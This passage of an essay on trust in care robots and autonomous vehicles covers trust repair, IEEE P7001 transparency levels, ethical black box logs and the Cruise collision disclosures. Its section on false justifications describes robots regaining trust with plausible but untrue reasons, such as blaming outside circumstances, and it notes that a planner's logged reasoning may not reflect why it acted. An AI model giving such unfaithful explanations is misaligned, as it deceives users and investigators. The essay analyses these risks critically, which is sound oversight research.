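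This needn't mean that people were unreasonable. Someone who has seen three mistakes has evidence that the robot makes mistakes, and would have to ignore that evidence to trust it as much as before. Moral conflicts are different, because a robot may repeatedly upset the same person by applying a rule consistently. If Annie refuses her heart tablet every Monday, her robot will ring the nurse every Monday. Her daughter would consider this a good record, while Annie may feel betrayed each week. Esterwood and Robert's result concerns mistakes, so it doesn't tell us whether justifications would also become less effective with repetition in moral conflicts. But by the third Monday Annie would have heard the reason twice, and might prefer a chance to change the limit.

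The best way to repair trust may also depend on the person. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, suggest that the mixed results of research on trust repair may come from people's different beliefs about robots' minds. An apology, for instance, might work better on someone who believes the robot can feel.

### Reasons that don't fit a robot

A reason that sounds normal from a person can be absurd from a robot. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) tested whether people would imagine "phantom costs", meaning hidden motives and risks, behind a generous offer. They showed Americans a picture of either a person or a small humanoid robot offering them a cookie. In some versions, the person or robot also offered two dollars for eating it. The explanation was always that the cookies were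 left over from a meal with friends.

The 292 people in the analysis rated how plausible it was that the stranger had just eaten cookies with friends. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average was 5.45 when the stranger was a person and 2.75 when it was a robot. People who found the story more plausible suspected fewer bad intentions, trusted the stranger more and were more likely to accept the cookie.

Lebrun and colleagues conclude that implausible reasons reduce trust, but their experiment can't establish this. They measured plausibility without varying it separately, and someone who already distrusts robots may well find a robot's reason less believable. They also didn't measure trust before the offer. They did randomise the comparison between the person and the robot, but its results don't fit their conclusion very well. Although the robot's reason was far less plausible, moral trust was about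 the same for both, and people rated the robot higher on performance trust. Lebrun and colleagues recommend a better test, in which the same robot gives some people a plausible reason and others an implausible one.

If they are right, plausibility helps people spot false reasons, but only those that clash with what they know about robots, such as a robot's claim to have cookies left over from lunch. "The nurse asked me to let her know" is plausible even when the request had nothing to do with the decision. A true reason can also sound odd. In one version of Annie's case, getting on with the laundry tipped the balance towards ringing the nurse, but she may find that hard to believe. A designer who chose whichever reason people found most plausible might replace the true reason with a false one.

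### Can a false justification earn forgiveness?

Webb's players couldn't see what the robot was doing when it refused to come. Its message about the evacuation was true, but a robot standing idle in the next room could have sent the same message. The players would have had the same evidence, so there is no reason to expect their ratings to differ. The experiment therefore shows that the reason was persuasive, but not that its truth affected the ratings.

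Other results suggest that a false reason could repair trust better than a true one. In Kox's experiment, admitting an error repaired moral trust, but admitting a choice didn't. A robot that had knowingly led its partner into danger might therefore regain more trust by claiming that it hadn't seen the threat. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then explained why. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. A company that tuned its robot's explanations to maximise trust could easily end up with a robot that always blames outside circumstances, even when they weren't the cause.

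Denials sometimes help people regain trust too. *I Don't Believe You* (2019) describes research in which participants judged a tax accountant accused of deliberately misfiling a return. They trusted the accountant more after a denial that blamed office politics than after an apology. Kox and colleagues found that the evidence on robots conflicts, with denials working better after breaches of integrity in some experiments and apologies working better in others.

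Listeners may even supply a justification themselves. PsyPost's *Robots that lie* reports on people's reactions to three kinds of deception by robots. People disapproved most of a cleaning robot with a hidden camera, but some suggested that it might be filming for security. They approved most of a robot that lied to a patient to spare her pain. The participants knew about the lie, so they could judge whether it was kind. Annie couldn't judge the story about the nurse's request that way, because she would believe it.

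A manufacturer might expect honesty to pay because people punish a lie when they discover it. Whether it does depends on how often they discover it. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients keep trusting the robot after a true justification, and 80 do so after a more appealing false one. Suppose also that everyone who discovers the lie stops trusting the robot. If a fraction *d* of those 80 discover it, the number who still trust the robot is

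80 × (1 − *d*),

which is below 60 only if *d* is more than 25%. In Webb's game, *d* would have been zero. These figures are invented, and they leave out the damage if one patient's discovery reaches the newspapers. But they show why measuring trust won't by itself teach a company to tell the truth, even over a long period, if patients rarely have a way to check.

Researchers could test the effect of a false justification with a robot that decides by an explicit rule and logs each decision, so that they know the real reason. The robot would break a norm and then give some people the reason in the log, others an equally polite and plausible reason that the log contradicts, and the rest no reason. If the true and false reasons restored the same amount of trust, people's forgiveness wouldn't depend on whether the robot gave its real reason. The researchers could then show everyone the log and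 measure trust again. The people who had heard the false reason would learn that the robot had lied about breaking the norm, and their moral trust would probably fall further than if it had given no reason.

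## What has to be transparent to users, certifiers, investigators and the public?

Annie may never read her robot's log, but she still benefits if a certifier examines the robot before it goes on sale, or if an investigator reads the log after something goes wrong, because either might catch a false justification. All three need different information. "Waiting carried a 2% risk" may satisfy Annie, for example, but a certifier needs to know about more than one afternoon.

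P7001, the IEEE standard that supplied the definition of transparency used here, sets separate requirements for five groups of people. Winfield and colleagues described it while it was still a draft. The final version, IEEE 7001-2021, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (IEEE, 2021), came out in March 2022. It was still current in August 2026, and IEEE (2022) lists no project to revise it.

### Five groups with different questions

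| Group | What they need to find out | At the lowest level they get | Higher levels add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | What the robot is doing and why | A manual | Answers to their questions |
| Public and bystanders | Whether it is a machine, and what it records about them | A robot that identifies itself as a machine | Warnings and information about the data it collects |
| Safety certifiers | Whether it is safe and fit for its purpose | Documents showing how the maker checked it | Source code, test materials and details of the training data |
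| Accident investigators | What happened and why | A recording of the robot's surroundings | Logged decisions, with the reasons for them |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | What to tell a court, inquiry or insurer | Proof of certified quality management | An ethical risk assessment and records of how the company governs itself |

Certifiers have to check both that the maker built the system correctly (*verification*) and that it is the right system to build (*validation*). For Annie's robot, a certifier could verify that the program applies its 1% limit without error. Validating the robot would also require checking whether 1% is a sensible limit for people who refuse their medicine.

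Investigators and lawyers may want the same log for conflicting purposes. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) explains that air accident investigators try to prevent the next accident. The paper adds that nobody may use the information they collect to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Similar rules inside airlines and hospitals encourage staff to speak openly. Under P7001, however, lawyers draw on the same information as investigators. A manufacturer that expects lawyers to use its log against it has a reason to record as little as possible.

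Five groups may also be too few. Annie's nurse has to act on what the robot tells her and explain it to Annie, so she needs more detail than Annie. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, lists staff in her position separately from the people a decision affects, and gives particular attention to children and vulnerable people. A later ISO/IEC standard (2025) also sets goals by group, and its longer list includes developers, auditors and regulators.

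### The levels for users and investigators

P7001 sets a transparency scale for each group, from 0 (none) to 5. Each level above 0 describes a feature, and an assessor only has to decide whether the robot has it.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
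| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

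Most of these descriptions come from the summary by Winfield and colleagues, which abridges the draft, covers only robots and leaves level 5 for users undefined. Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, give its definition from an August 2021 draft and report that the published standard has no significant changes relevant to their work. The first two levels for users are also broader in that draft than in the summary. Level 1 requires accessible information about how the system operates, which needn't be a manual, and level 2 requires interactive training material.

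The transparency levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot can reach level 4 only if it also meets levels 1 to 3. The Bristol robot's recorder stored the options, their scores and the rules applied, which is much of what level 4 is meant to provide. But the robot couldn't have scored above level 2, because level 3 requires a standard log format and none existed for robots at the time.

A robot can reach a higher level for users without meeting the lower ones. For example, a robot with a "why" button but no manual is at level 3. A higher level isn't necessarily better for the user, and Annie might learn more from a good manual than from a robot that constantly explains itself.

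P7001 rates transparency separately for each group, so a robot can score 3 for users and 0 for investigators. Annie could then ask the robot why it rang the nurse, but neither she nor an assessor could check the answer. To judge whether the robot's answers are honest, as the standard requires, the assessor needs something like the logged reasons from level 4 for investigators.

Researchers have begun to use the standard. *Mind The Gap* tested its levels for users through a questionnaire and interviews with designers of algorithmic systems. They thought transparency was important but hard to implement, and they welcomed support, yet many didn't find the standard's recommendations particularly appropriate. Part of the difficulty may be that, as IEEE acknowledges, the standard doesn't specify how to build transparency into a system. In *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with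 anthropomorphic service robots*, the experimenters created a "transparent" version of a service robot by following the standard's requirements for users and bystanders. This version gave people more information and used gestures and signs.

### What does "compliant" tell a buyer?

A system complies with P7001 if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. A care robot with a manual but no log or safety documents would comply. If each group gets a single score from 0 to 5, there are 7,776 possible sets of scores, and all of them comply except the one with 0 for every group.

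Winfield and colleagues say that stating only that a system is compliant would be misleading. A *system transparency assessment* should give the level of transparency for each group and the evidence for it. Whether those levels are high enough depends on how much harm the robot could do, so they recommend that designers choose the levels after an ethical risk assessment. Someone buying a robot for Annie should ask for the levels for all five groups and why the maker didn't aim for higher ones.

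### RoboTED, a robot teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate a transparency assessment on RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes. It recognises faces, shuffles and crawls, and talks to children through a chatbot that runs on remote computers. An earlier risk assessment had found that a child might become addicted to the bear, trust it too much or believe that it cares for her. It also found that the bear might be hacked and had no data log. The transparency assessment assumes that the maker has since added a log.

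To see what the scores leave out, suppose a six-year-old tells RoboTED that another child is hitting her, and RoboTED advises her to keep the hitting secret.

**Users (levels 1 and 2).** Parents get a manual that explains the risks and how to check that personal data has been deleted. Parents and children also get an interactive online guide. The bear has no "why" function, so parents can't ask it why it recommended secrecy. They also can't ask what it would say if their daughter told it that an adult was hitting her.

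At level 1 for the public, RoboTED announces that it is a robot when it is switched on or wakes up. A friend who arrives in the middle of a game won't hear the announcement. Her parents may want to know whether the bear recorded her face, but information about data collection is introduced at level 2.

The bear reaches level 2 for transparency to certifiers, who can read descriptions of the system and how the maker validated it. It meets a European standard for the safety of electric toys, but the assessment doesn't record whether anyone tested how the chatbot responds to a child who is being hurt.

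At level 2, the log might show investigators what the girl said and how the bear answered. It need not include the bear's decisions or the reasons for them, and the chatbot that produced the answer runs outside the bear. An investigator may therefore be unable to tell whether the speech recogniser misheard "hitting" or whether the chatbot had instructions about keeping secrets.

Lawyers have level 2 transparency, so they can obtain the ethical risk assessment, which shows that the maker knew children might trust the bear too much. They don't get the audit trail that might show who decided to sell the bear anyway.

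The paper's other example, a fictional vacuum cleaner for hospitals, has a more demanding specification. Its log must include high-level decisions, and its maker must keep complete audit trails. The company leaves out the reasons for decisions, arguing that the machine has few behaviours and doesn't learn. That seems fair for a vacuum cleaner, but a chatbot can say almost anything, so RoboTED's maker couldn't make the same argument.

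### What the ethical black box records

The transparency levels for investigators depend on a recorder. Winfield and Marina Jirotka, an Oxford computer scientist, proposed one for all robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They called it "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to use robots around people without it. Charisi and colleagues explain that if an ethical robot's recorder stores each internal state of its ethical reasoning before an accident, an investigator can find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision.

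That depends on what the recorder stores. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a draft standard for the device, with fields for the following:

- the robot's movements, both those its controller demanded and those it actually made
- readings from touch, distance, temperature and motion sensors
- camera images and sound from the microphones
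- commands to the robot and its replies, as text
- battery level and wireless connection
- a four-digit code for each decision, with a reason in words

In one example, the code stands for turning left and the reason is "obstacle detected". But every field on this list is optional, and the manufacturer chooses what the codes mean. A recorder could comply with the draft while storing little more than the time. Even the robot's version number is optional, although an investigator would need it to find out which rule Annie's robot was running. According to IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, investigators have already learned from recorders in driverless cars what went wrong but not why. They could have the same problem with a robot if its manufacturer left out the reasons.

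The recorder also has limited memory and overwrites its oldest records when full. In the draft's example, a robot stores a 307,200-byte image every ten seconds. That is 8,640 images a day, or about 2.7 gigabytes, so a 16-gigabyte recorder would fill up in about six days. The recorder stores decisions in the same memory as the images, so if Annie's daughter complained two weeks later, the record of Annie's refusal would be gone unless someone had copied it.

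Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect what the robot does. One benefit the draft claims is that a robot could answer "Why did you just do that?" by looking up its own records. That would break the rule because data would flow back to the robot, as Winfield and colleagues admit in a footnote. A designer could avoid the problem by giving the robot a separate copy of the records.

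Each record ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the record. If part of the record changes by accident, the checksum no longer matches. The checksum gives little protection against a dishonest manufacturer, who could alter the record and calculate a new one.

### What can an investigator reconstruct?

*Robot Accident Investigation* presents a fictional case to illustrate the use of a recorder. Rose, an elderly woman, falls off a chair while reaching into a high cupboard. Her robot should call for help but doesn't, and a neighbour finds her. Rose remembers nothing after the fall, and a paramedic remembers only that the robot was wandering about.

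The log shows that the robot repeatedly lost its connection to the hub that links it to the sensors in Rose's flat. It contains faulty sensor readings and no sign that the robot detected the fall. It also shows that the robot asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose presumably didn't understand the request. The log can't show why the sensors were faulty, but a cleaner tells the investigators that she regularly wipes the robot with disinfectant.

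The investigators then look for causes by asking whether each event would have happened without another. They conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall. They also find that the lost connection would have prevented an alarm even if the robot's own sensors had worked, so telling the cleaner to stop using disinfectant isn't enough. They recommend adding a backup connection and having the robot report such faults to an engineer instead of to Rose.

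This story shows how a log and witnesses might complement each other, but its writers chose what the log would contain. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a better test. In February 2024, volunteers acted out an accident with a real exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things. Two investigators who didn't know the script then inspected the scene, interviewed the volunteers and read the log.

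In the script, Paul, a warehouse worker wearing the exoskeleton, scuffles with his colleague Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul later goes back to work without a supervisor, and a box falls on his face. The recorder stored 12 values every second, six about the muscles in Paul's arms and six about the exoskeleton's elbows, but on the day a fault stopped it from capturing any readings from the muscle sensors.

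| Question | Evidence in the log | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | No arm movement by the exoskeleton during the scuffle, but muscle readings missing | Possibly not | Low |
| Why did the box fall on Paul? | All values dropped to zero | The exoskeleton lost power | High |

The second conclusion was correct, because the organisers had disconnected the power on purpose. But they overstate the case when they call the row of zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence", because zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. For this reason, they later recommend that the recorder store a regular "heartbeat" to show that the robot is working. Paul's testimony that the exoskeleton stopped him from protecting his face helps to rule out a recorder failure.

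The trial suggests that investigators can use a log to answer a question that witnesses can't. It doesn't show how much the log helped, because no other team investigated the same accident without one. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, was also a co-author of *Robot Accident Investigation*, so he knew the method better than most investigators would. The exoskeleton also made no moral decisions, so the trial didn't test what an ethical robot's log would be for, which is working out why the robot put one person's safety above another's privacy.

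### Logs that are complete but hard to understand

The two investigators found the log hard to interpret, although it had only 12 columns. They wanted an expert on exoskeletons and a tool that could plot the data or play it back. P7001 does not require such tools for investigators until level 5, and the trial suggests that they may be needed at a lower level. A maker can reach level 4 with a log that records all the reasons for each decision, even if no outsider can follow it.

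Better tools would probably be enough for an exoskeleton or a robot with explicit rules, but they help less with a neural network. The group that drafted P7001 discussed whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand its behaviour. Under the standard's definition, such a system shouldn't count as transparent, because the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it.

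The log's field for reasons is a particular risk when a robot uses a learned planner. A maker could fill it with the planner's written reasoning, which may not reflect why the robot acted. The log would then appear to meet level 4, and an investigator might trust this reasoning more than a spoken explanation because it came from a black box recorder. It would be safer to label the text as the planner's output and to store whatever the investigator needs to rerun the decision.

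### Does putting a log in context distort it?

The system could also make its log intelligible by summarising it. Some of P7001's drafters doubted that this was desirable, because the system would be interpreting events and could introduce bias or errors. Suppose the log contains "refusal detected, confidence 55%", and the summary reads "Annie refused her tablet". An investigator who saw only the summary would miss the most important fact about the case, which is that the system was only 55% confident she had refused.

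But raw data can mislead too, as the row of zeros might have done. Macrae and his colleague thought they should have read the log before the interviews, so that they could ask better questions. They also warned that logs are persuasive but record only part of what happened, so investigators who read them first may stop looking for the rest.

It is best to provide both the log and a summary, with each sentence of the summary linked to the log entries behind it. The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a summary can't replace the log. Annie is less well protected because she will probably only ever hear the summary. Somebody else therefore has to compare a sample of the robot's answers with the log.

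### Privacy and security

A recorder that helps investigators may also record Annie's illnesses, her visitors and everything she says in her own home. Explanations can also reveal private information. Winfield and colleagues point out that some of RoboTED's explanations could disclose personal details about the child who owns it. If Annie's neighbour presses the "why" button, a faithful answer might tell him that she takes heart tablets. The robot needs to identify who is asking, and sometimes it should refuse to answer.

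The hospital vacuum cleaner avoids the problem by recording no personal data. Annie's robot can't do this, because its decision was about her health. It could leave out images and sound and store only the belief "Annie has refused", along with the risks and the limit. The records would take up far less memory, so they would last longer. But if Annie had really said "not now, love", nobody could discover the mistake. A reasonable compromise might be to keep a short, encrypted sound clip from each refusal, which only an investigator could open, with Annie's agreement.

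Transparency can also weaken security, since secrecy is often a system's first defence. Someone who knew exactly how the robot recognises a nurse could pretend to be one and ask about Annie's health. A maker can partly address this problem by disclosing how it protects information without revealing how to get at it. For example, it can say that it encrypts the log but keep the key secret. One of P7001's examples is a medical system in which an assessor checks that patients' data is encrypted and that only listed providers can see it.

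Different groups can also be given different levels of access. A certifier can examine the code that recognises nurses, while the public learns only that somebody has examined it. This protects Annie from impostors, but she has to take the certifier's word that the code works.

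## How does a society come to trust robots, and how does it stop?

Most people know even less about Annie's robot than she does. They will never press its "why" button or read its log, and many will never encounter a robot like it. But as voters, neighbours and relatives of patients, they help decide whether anyone may use such robots. They have to rely on what certifiers, investigators, courts, journalists and the maker tell them.

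### Why social trust isn't a sum of individual trust

Suppose 100,000 homes have a robot like Annie's, and in 12 of them each year the robot seriously harms someone by mishandling a refusal. The other 99,988 households see nothing wrong, so if each household judged by its own experience, nearly all would trust the robot. Someone who read about all 12 cases in the newspaper might not trust it at all.

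Neither would know how many of these patients would have come to serious harm without a robot. If the answer is 30, the robots prevent 18 cases a year, but if it is 5, they add 7. No household can work this out from its own experience, and neither can a newspaper reader. Somebody has to collect records from all the homes with robots and compare them with records from homes without one.

Buyers and the public can also want different things. In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, Benjamin Kuipers (2018), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, discusses a driverless car that must either hit a pedestrian or crash and harm its passengers. He points out that the public has little reason to allow the car on the roads if it would sacrifice the pedestrian, and that nobody has much reason to buy it if it would sacrifice the passengers. A 2016 survey found the same conflict within individuals.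 People approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers no matter what. A company could therefore earn the trust of all its customers by building a car that would hit a pedestrian to protect its passengers.

### Kuipers on trust between strangers

Kuipers explains ethics by a society's need for trust. A society gains resources when its members cooperate, and they can cooperate only if they trust one another. Morality and other social norms encourage people to behave in a trustworthy way.

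He illustrates the problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners must each decide whether to testify against the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both testify, each serves three. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the other serves four years. Whatever the other does, each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by testifying. Two prisoners who consider only their own sentences will therefore serve three years each, when they could have served one. A robot that maximises its own narrow measure of success could similarly exploit people's trust, without any malice, and people would learn not to cooperate with it.

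In a later essay, *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), Kuipers extends this to people who have never met. A driver goes through a green light because she expects strangers to stop at the red one. Kuipers draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that trust makes life manageable by letting people act as though only a few futures were possible. A driver who considered everything other drivers might do would never cross the junction. If such trust fades, people cooperate less and put more effort into protecting themselves.

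Kuipers thinks driverless cars can earn this kind of trust through ordinary driving, by obeying traffic laws, signalling their intentions and giving way to others. People can watch all this from the pavement, so they don't need an explanation. He adds that if many cars share the same ethical knowledge, the behaviour of one is evidence about all of them. This should help the public judge driverless cars faster than it can judge human drivers, but one car's bad decision also casts doubt on the whole fleet.

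But ordinary driving is weak evidence of how a car will act in rare emergencies. A car might give way to pedestrians and other drivers for years before anyone finds out what it does when an injured person is underneath it. The public depends on companies and investigators to report what happened in such cases.

Companies may have a reason to keep quiet about their driverless cars' crashes. Kuipers describes the Public Goods Game, in which players pay into a pool that is multiplied and then shared equally, even with players who paid nothing. Public trust in driverless cars may work like this pool. Suppose there are four companies, and a company that is candid about its crashes loses 3 units but adds 8 units of public trust, which all four share equally. The candid company gets back only 2 units, so it ends up 1 unit worse off than if it had kept quiet.

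| Companies that are candid | Net gain for each candid company | Net gain for each secretive company |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 5 | – |
| Three | 3 | 6 |
| One | −1 | 2 |
| None | – | 0 |

All four companies do better if everyone is candid than if nobody is. But whatever the others do, each company gains 1 more unit by keeping quiet. A regulator that discovers one concealment in four can remove this incentive by fining companies more than 4 units, because the expected fine then exceeds the 1 unit gained. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the damage to the whole industry when a concealment is discovered.

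### Does good governance produce public trust?

Winfield and Jirotka, who proposed the ethical black box, argue that public trust depends on institutions like this regulator. In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (2018), they describe a chain in which ethical principles lead to standards, standards lead to regulation, and regulation helps to build public trust. They define *ethical governance* as the processes, procedures, cultures and values meant to ensure the highest standards of behaviour, and they call it necessary but not sufficient for trust.

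Ethical principles have influenced standards. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, incorporates the research council's principles of robotics, and P7001 grew out of an IEEE initiative on ethics. Winfield and Jirotka counted ten sets of principles for robots and AI published by December 2017, seven of them that year, but found little evidence that companies were putting principles into practice.

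Most standards are voluntary, so they don't automatically lead to regulation. A standard becomes binding if a regulator won't license products that don't meet it, and governments can do much the same by writing standards into contracts. A health service buying care robots, for instance, could require logs that record the reasons for each decision.

The evidence is weakest for the link from regulation to trust. Winfield and Jirotka's main example is airliners, which they suggest people trust partly because the industry is highly regulated, has an outstanding safety record, and investigates accidents publicly and thoroughly. This is plausible, but thorough investigations probably wouldn't keep people flying if crashes were frequent, and the example can't separate the effect of regulation from the effect of safety.

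In European surveys about robots and autonomous systems, the share of people with a positive overall attitude fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014. In 2014, the share was 82% among people who had experience with robots and 60% among those who didn't, and 89% of respondents thought the technology needed careful management.

These surveys are old, and they measured general attitudes to robots rather than trust in driverless cars. They also can't show what causes trust. Using a robot may make people like robots, or people who already like robots may be more likely to use one. The 89% figure suggests that people want oversight, but not that oversight would increase their trust in robots. To test whether it would, researchers could measure trust before and after one region introduced an independent accident investigator, and compare the change with that in a similar region that didn't.

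Governance is also probably not necessary for people to use a technology. Winfield and Jirotka themselves call for urgent attention to the governance of AI because it is already pervasive in search engines and personal assistants. Their claim is stronger if it is about deserved trust. *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, by Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues, reports that participants in a 2023 seminar described the aim as ensuring that people have *good reason* to believe that robots are aligned with their legitimate interests. However much the public liked robots, it would have little reason to believe this if nobody inspected them and investigated their failures.

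Winfield and Jirotka distinguish transparency of *product*, which concerns the robot, from transparency of *process*, which concerns the people who develop and govern it. A robot can keep an excellent log while the company that owns it tells nobody what the log contains, and something close to this happened in San Francisco.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car braked hard but ran her over before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

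Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find out why, and summarised the findings in a post. The car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle, but it misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It also failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. The car followed its rule using incorrect information, much as Annie's robot might if it misclassified "not now, love" as a refusal.

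The engineers could reconstruct all this, so the car was fairly transparent to them. Regulators learned the facts more slowly.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | Cruise briefs officials without mentioning the dragging. Its written report to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, omits it too, but Cruise also sends NHTSA a video that shows it. |
| 11 October | A second written report to NHTSA omits the dragging. |
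| 13 October | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) receives the full video, after learning of the dragging from another government agency. |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless cars. |
| 3 November | Cruise describes the dragging in a report to NHTSA for the first time. |

The dates of the reports come from NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement that Cruise and the regulator signed in September 2024. The rules at the time of the collision required a report within one day and an update on the tenth day. The form required a written description of events before, during and after the crash, so sending a video was not enough.

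Cruise and the DMV disagree about the meeting on 3 October. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise didn't disclose that the car had moved again. A review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the company had played, or tried to play, the full video at its briefings, and that poor internet connections had probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it. But Cruise had planned to let the "video speak for itself", and the review found that nobody from the company pointed out the dragging, even though more than 100 employees had known about it before the meetings.

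Some reports had blamed Cruise's driverless car for causing the accident, and the company's leaders were preoccupied with making it known that a human driver had hit the woman first. This was true, but anyone who heard only this would have been badly misled about how the car had behaved. Fortune (2024) reported that Quinn Emanuel criticised the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to its regulators.

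Whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone depends partly on which communication you consider. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead regulators in the oral briefings, but the criminal case concerned the written report. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise accepted responsibility in November 2024 for a charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while Cruise met certain conditions.

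### What the company lost

The fines were small for a company like Cruise. Claims Journal (2024) reports that California's Public Utilities Commission imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. NHTSA's settlement cost $1.5 million and the criminal fine was $500,000, bringing the total to about $2.1 million.

Losing permission to operate mattered much more. The DMV's order immediately stopped Cruise's commercial driverless service in California. Cruise then paused all driving nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Newsday reports. The recall fits Kuipers's point about shared knowledge, since one car's mistake was a reason to change every car. The chief executive and several other leaders left. GM (2024) announced in December that it would no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the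 considerable time and resources the work would need. The collision and its aftermath may have contributed to that decision, but GM's stated reason doesn't show that they did.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on two main grounds, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that its cars weren't safe for the public. When Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the result of a "self-inflicted wound", it came close to blaming only Cruise's lack of candor. That explanation is too simple, because the DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning.

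The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds that Cruise could continue testing cars with a safety driver on board. The DMV therefore withdrew its trust only from cars with nobody inside to correct them. It set no end date for the suspension and said it would restore the permits only after Cruise met its requirements.

The case is direct evidence about regulators, who changed what they allowed Cruise to do, but weaker evidence about the public. Even a survey that found lower trust after October 2023 couldn't separate the effects of the collision, the omissions and the news coverage. It is also unclear how much Cruise's failure damaged other companies. Regulators heavily scrutinized Waymo and Zoox too, according to Claims Journal, but those companies' vehicles had also been in crashes.

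### Could better governance have helped?

Winfield and Jirotka recommend five practices for companies:

- publish an ethical code of conduct, with a way for employees to raise concerns in confidence
- train everyone in ethics and responsible innovation
- assess the ethical risks of new products, and act on the findings
- be open about how the company governs itself
- really value ethical governance, and not use it as a smokescreen

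The first practice might have helped at Cruise, where more than 100 people knew about the dragging and any one of them could have alerted someone outside the briefing team. But a channel for concerns helps only if employees realise that something is wrong, and some at Cruise apparently believed that showing the video was enough. The fifth practice is the most important and the hardest to check, as Winfield and Jirotka admit. Before October 2023, an outsider would have struggled to tell whether Cruise valued candour or only said it did.

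Outside checks depend less on a company's sincerity. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. Winfield and Jirotka want an independent body to investigate accidents involving driverless cars, like those that investigate air accidents. Cruise chose and hired both the law firm and the engineers, and it published the engineers' report with confidential business information removed. Their findings are often unflattering to Cruise, which makes them more credible, but the public shouldn't have to depend on a company's willingness to pay for criticism of itself.

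NHTSA's settlement used monitoring to make up for some of the missing trust. For at least two years, Cruise had to report every 90 days on where its cars drove, significant software updates, known traffic violations and its measures of safety. It had to name the results that would lead it to reduce its operations. This is especially useful because a company that has named its limit in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad result. Cruise also had to submit a plan for describing incidents objectively, including its automated driving system's part in them.

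Most of these duties concern what the cars did and how safe they were. They give the regulator plenty of facts but don't give an injured person a right to an explanation. A society could therefore have strict reporting rules and still leave Annie with no way to make her robot's manufacturer answer her.

### O'Neill: information that people can't assess

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that disclosing more information doesn't help people place their trust well if they can't assess it. If the maker of Annie's robot published every log from 100,000 homes with the names removed, hardly anyone could tell from them whether the robot was safe. Some people might trust the maker more simply because it had published so much.

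The Cruise case supports her view, since even professional regulators could miss the crucial fact. The full video lasted 45 seconds and had nine panes, and Cruise left officials to notice for themselves that the car had dragged a pedestrian after it first stopped. Saying so in one sentence would have been more useful than showing the video alone.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that the public doesn't have to assess the information, as long as somebody competent does and can act on the result. The video eventually served this purpose, because the DMV could compare it with what Cruise had said. A company may also behave better if it knows that an expert will read its records, even if no customer does.

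The public then needs grounds for trusting the experts. But people can judge a regulator by simpler signs than a log, such as who pays it, whether it publishes its decisions, and whether it has ever refused or withdrawn a permit. If a regulator would let an unsafe company keep its permit, the permit is no evidence of safety. The DMV's order gave people a reason to trust Cruise less and some reason to take California's permits more seriously, though many Californians may not have seen it that way.

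O'Neill's objection is therefore strongest against disclosure that nobody can use. It suggests that regulators who demand more data should also hire people to read it, and should publish conclusions that others can question.

### Nguyen: scrutiny that changes the reasons

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries that public scrutiny can push experts to offer reasons other than their real ones, because non-experts may not understand or accept the real ones.

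Suppose the team that set the limit in Annie's robot included an experienced nurse. She recommended 1% because, in her judgment, patients whose robots report more often than that begin to hide their refusals. She can't prove this. At a public hearing, the company says it chose 1% because other manufacturers use the same figure. That reason is easier to defend, but it had nothing to do with the choice, so the company's explanation is unfaithful, just as a robot's can be.

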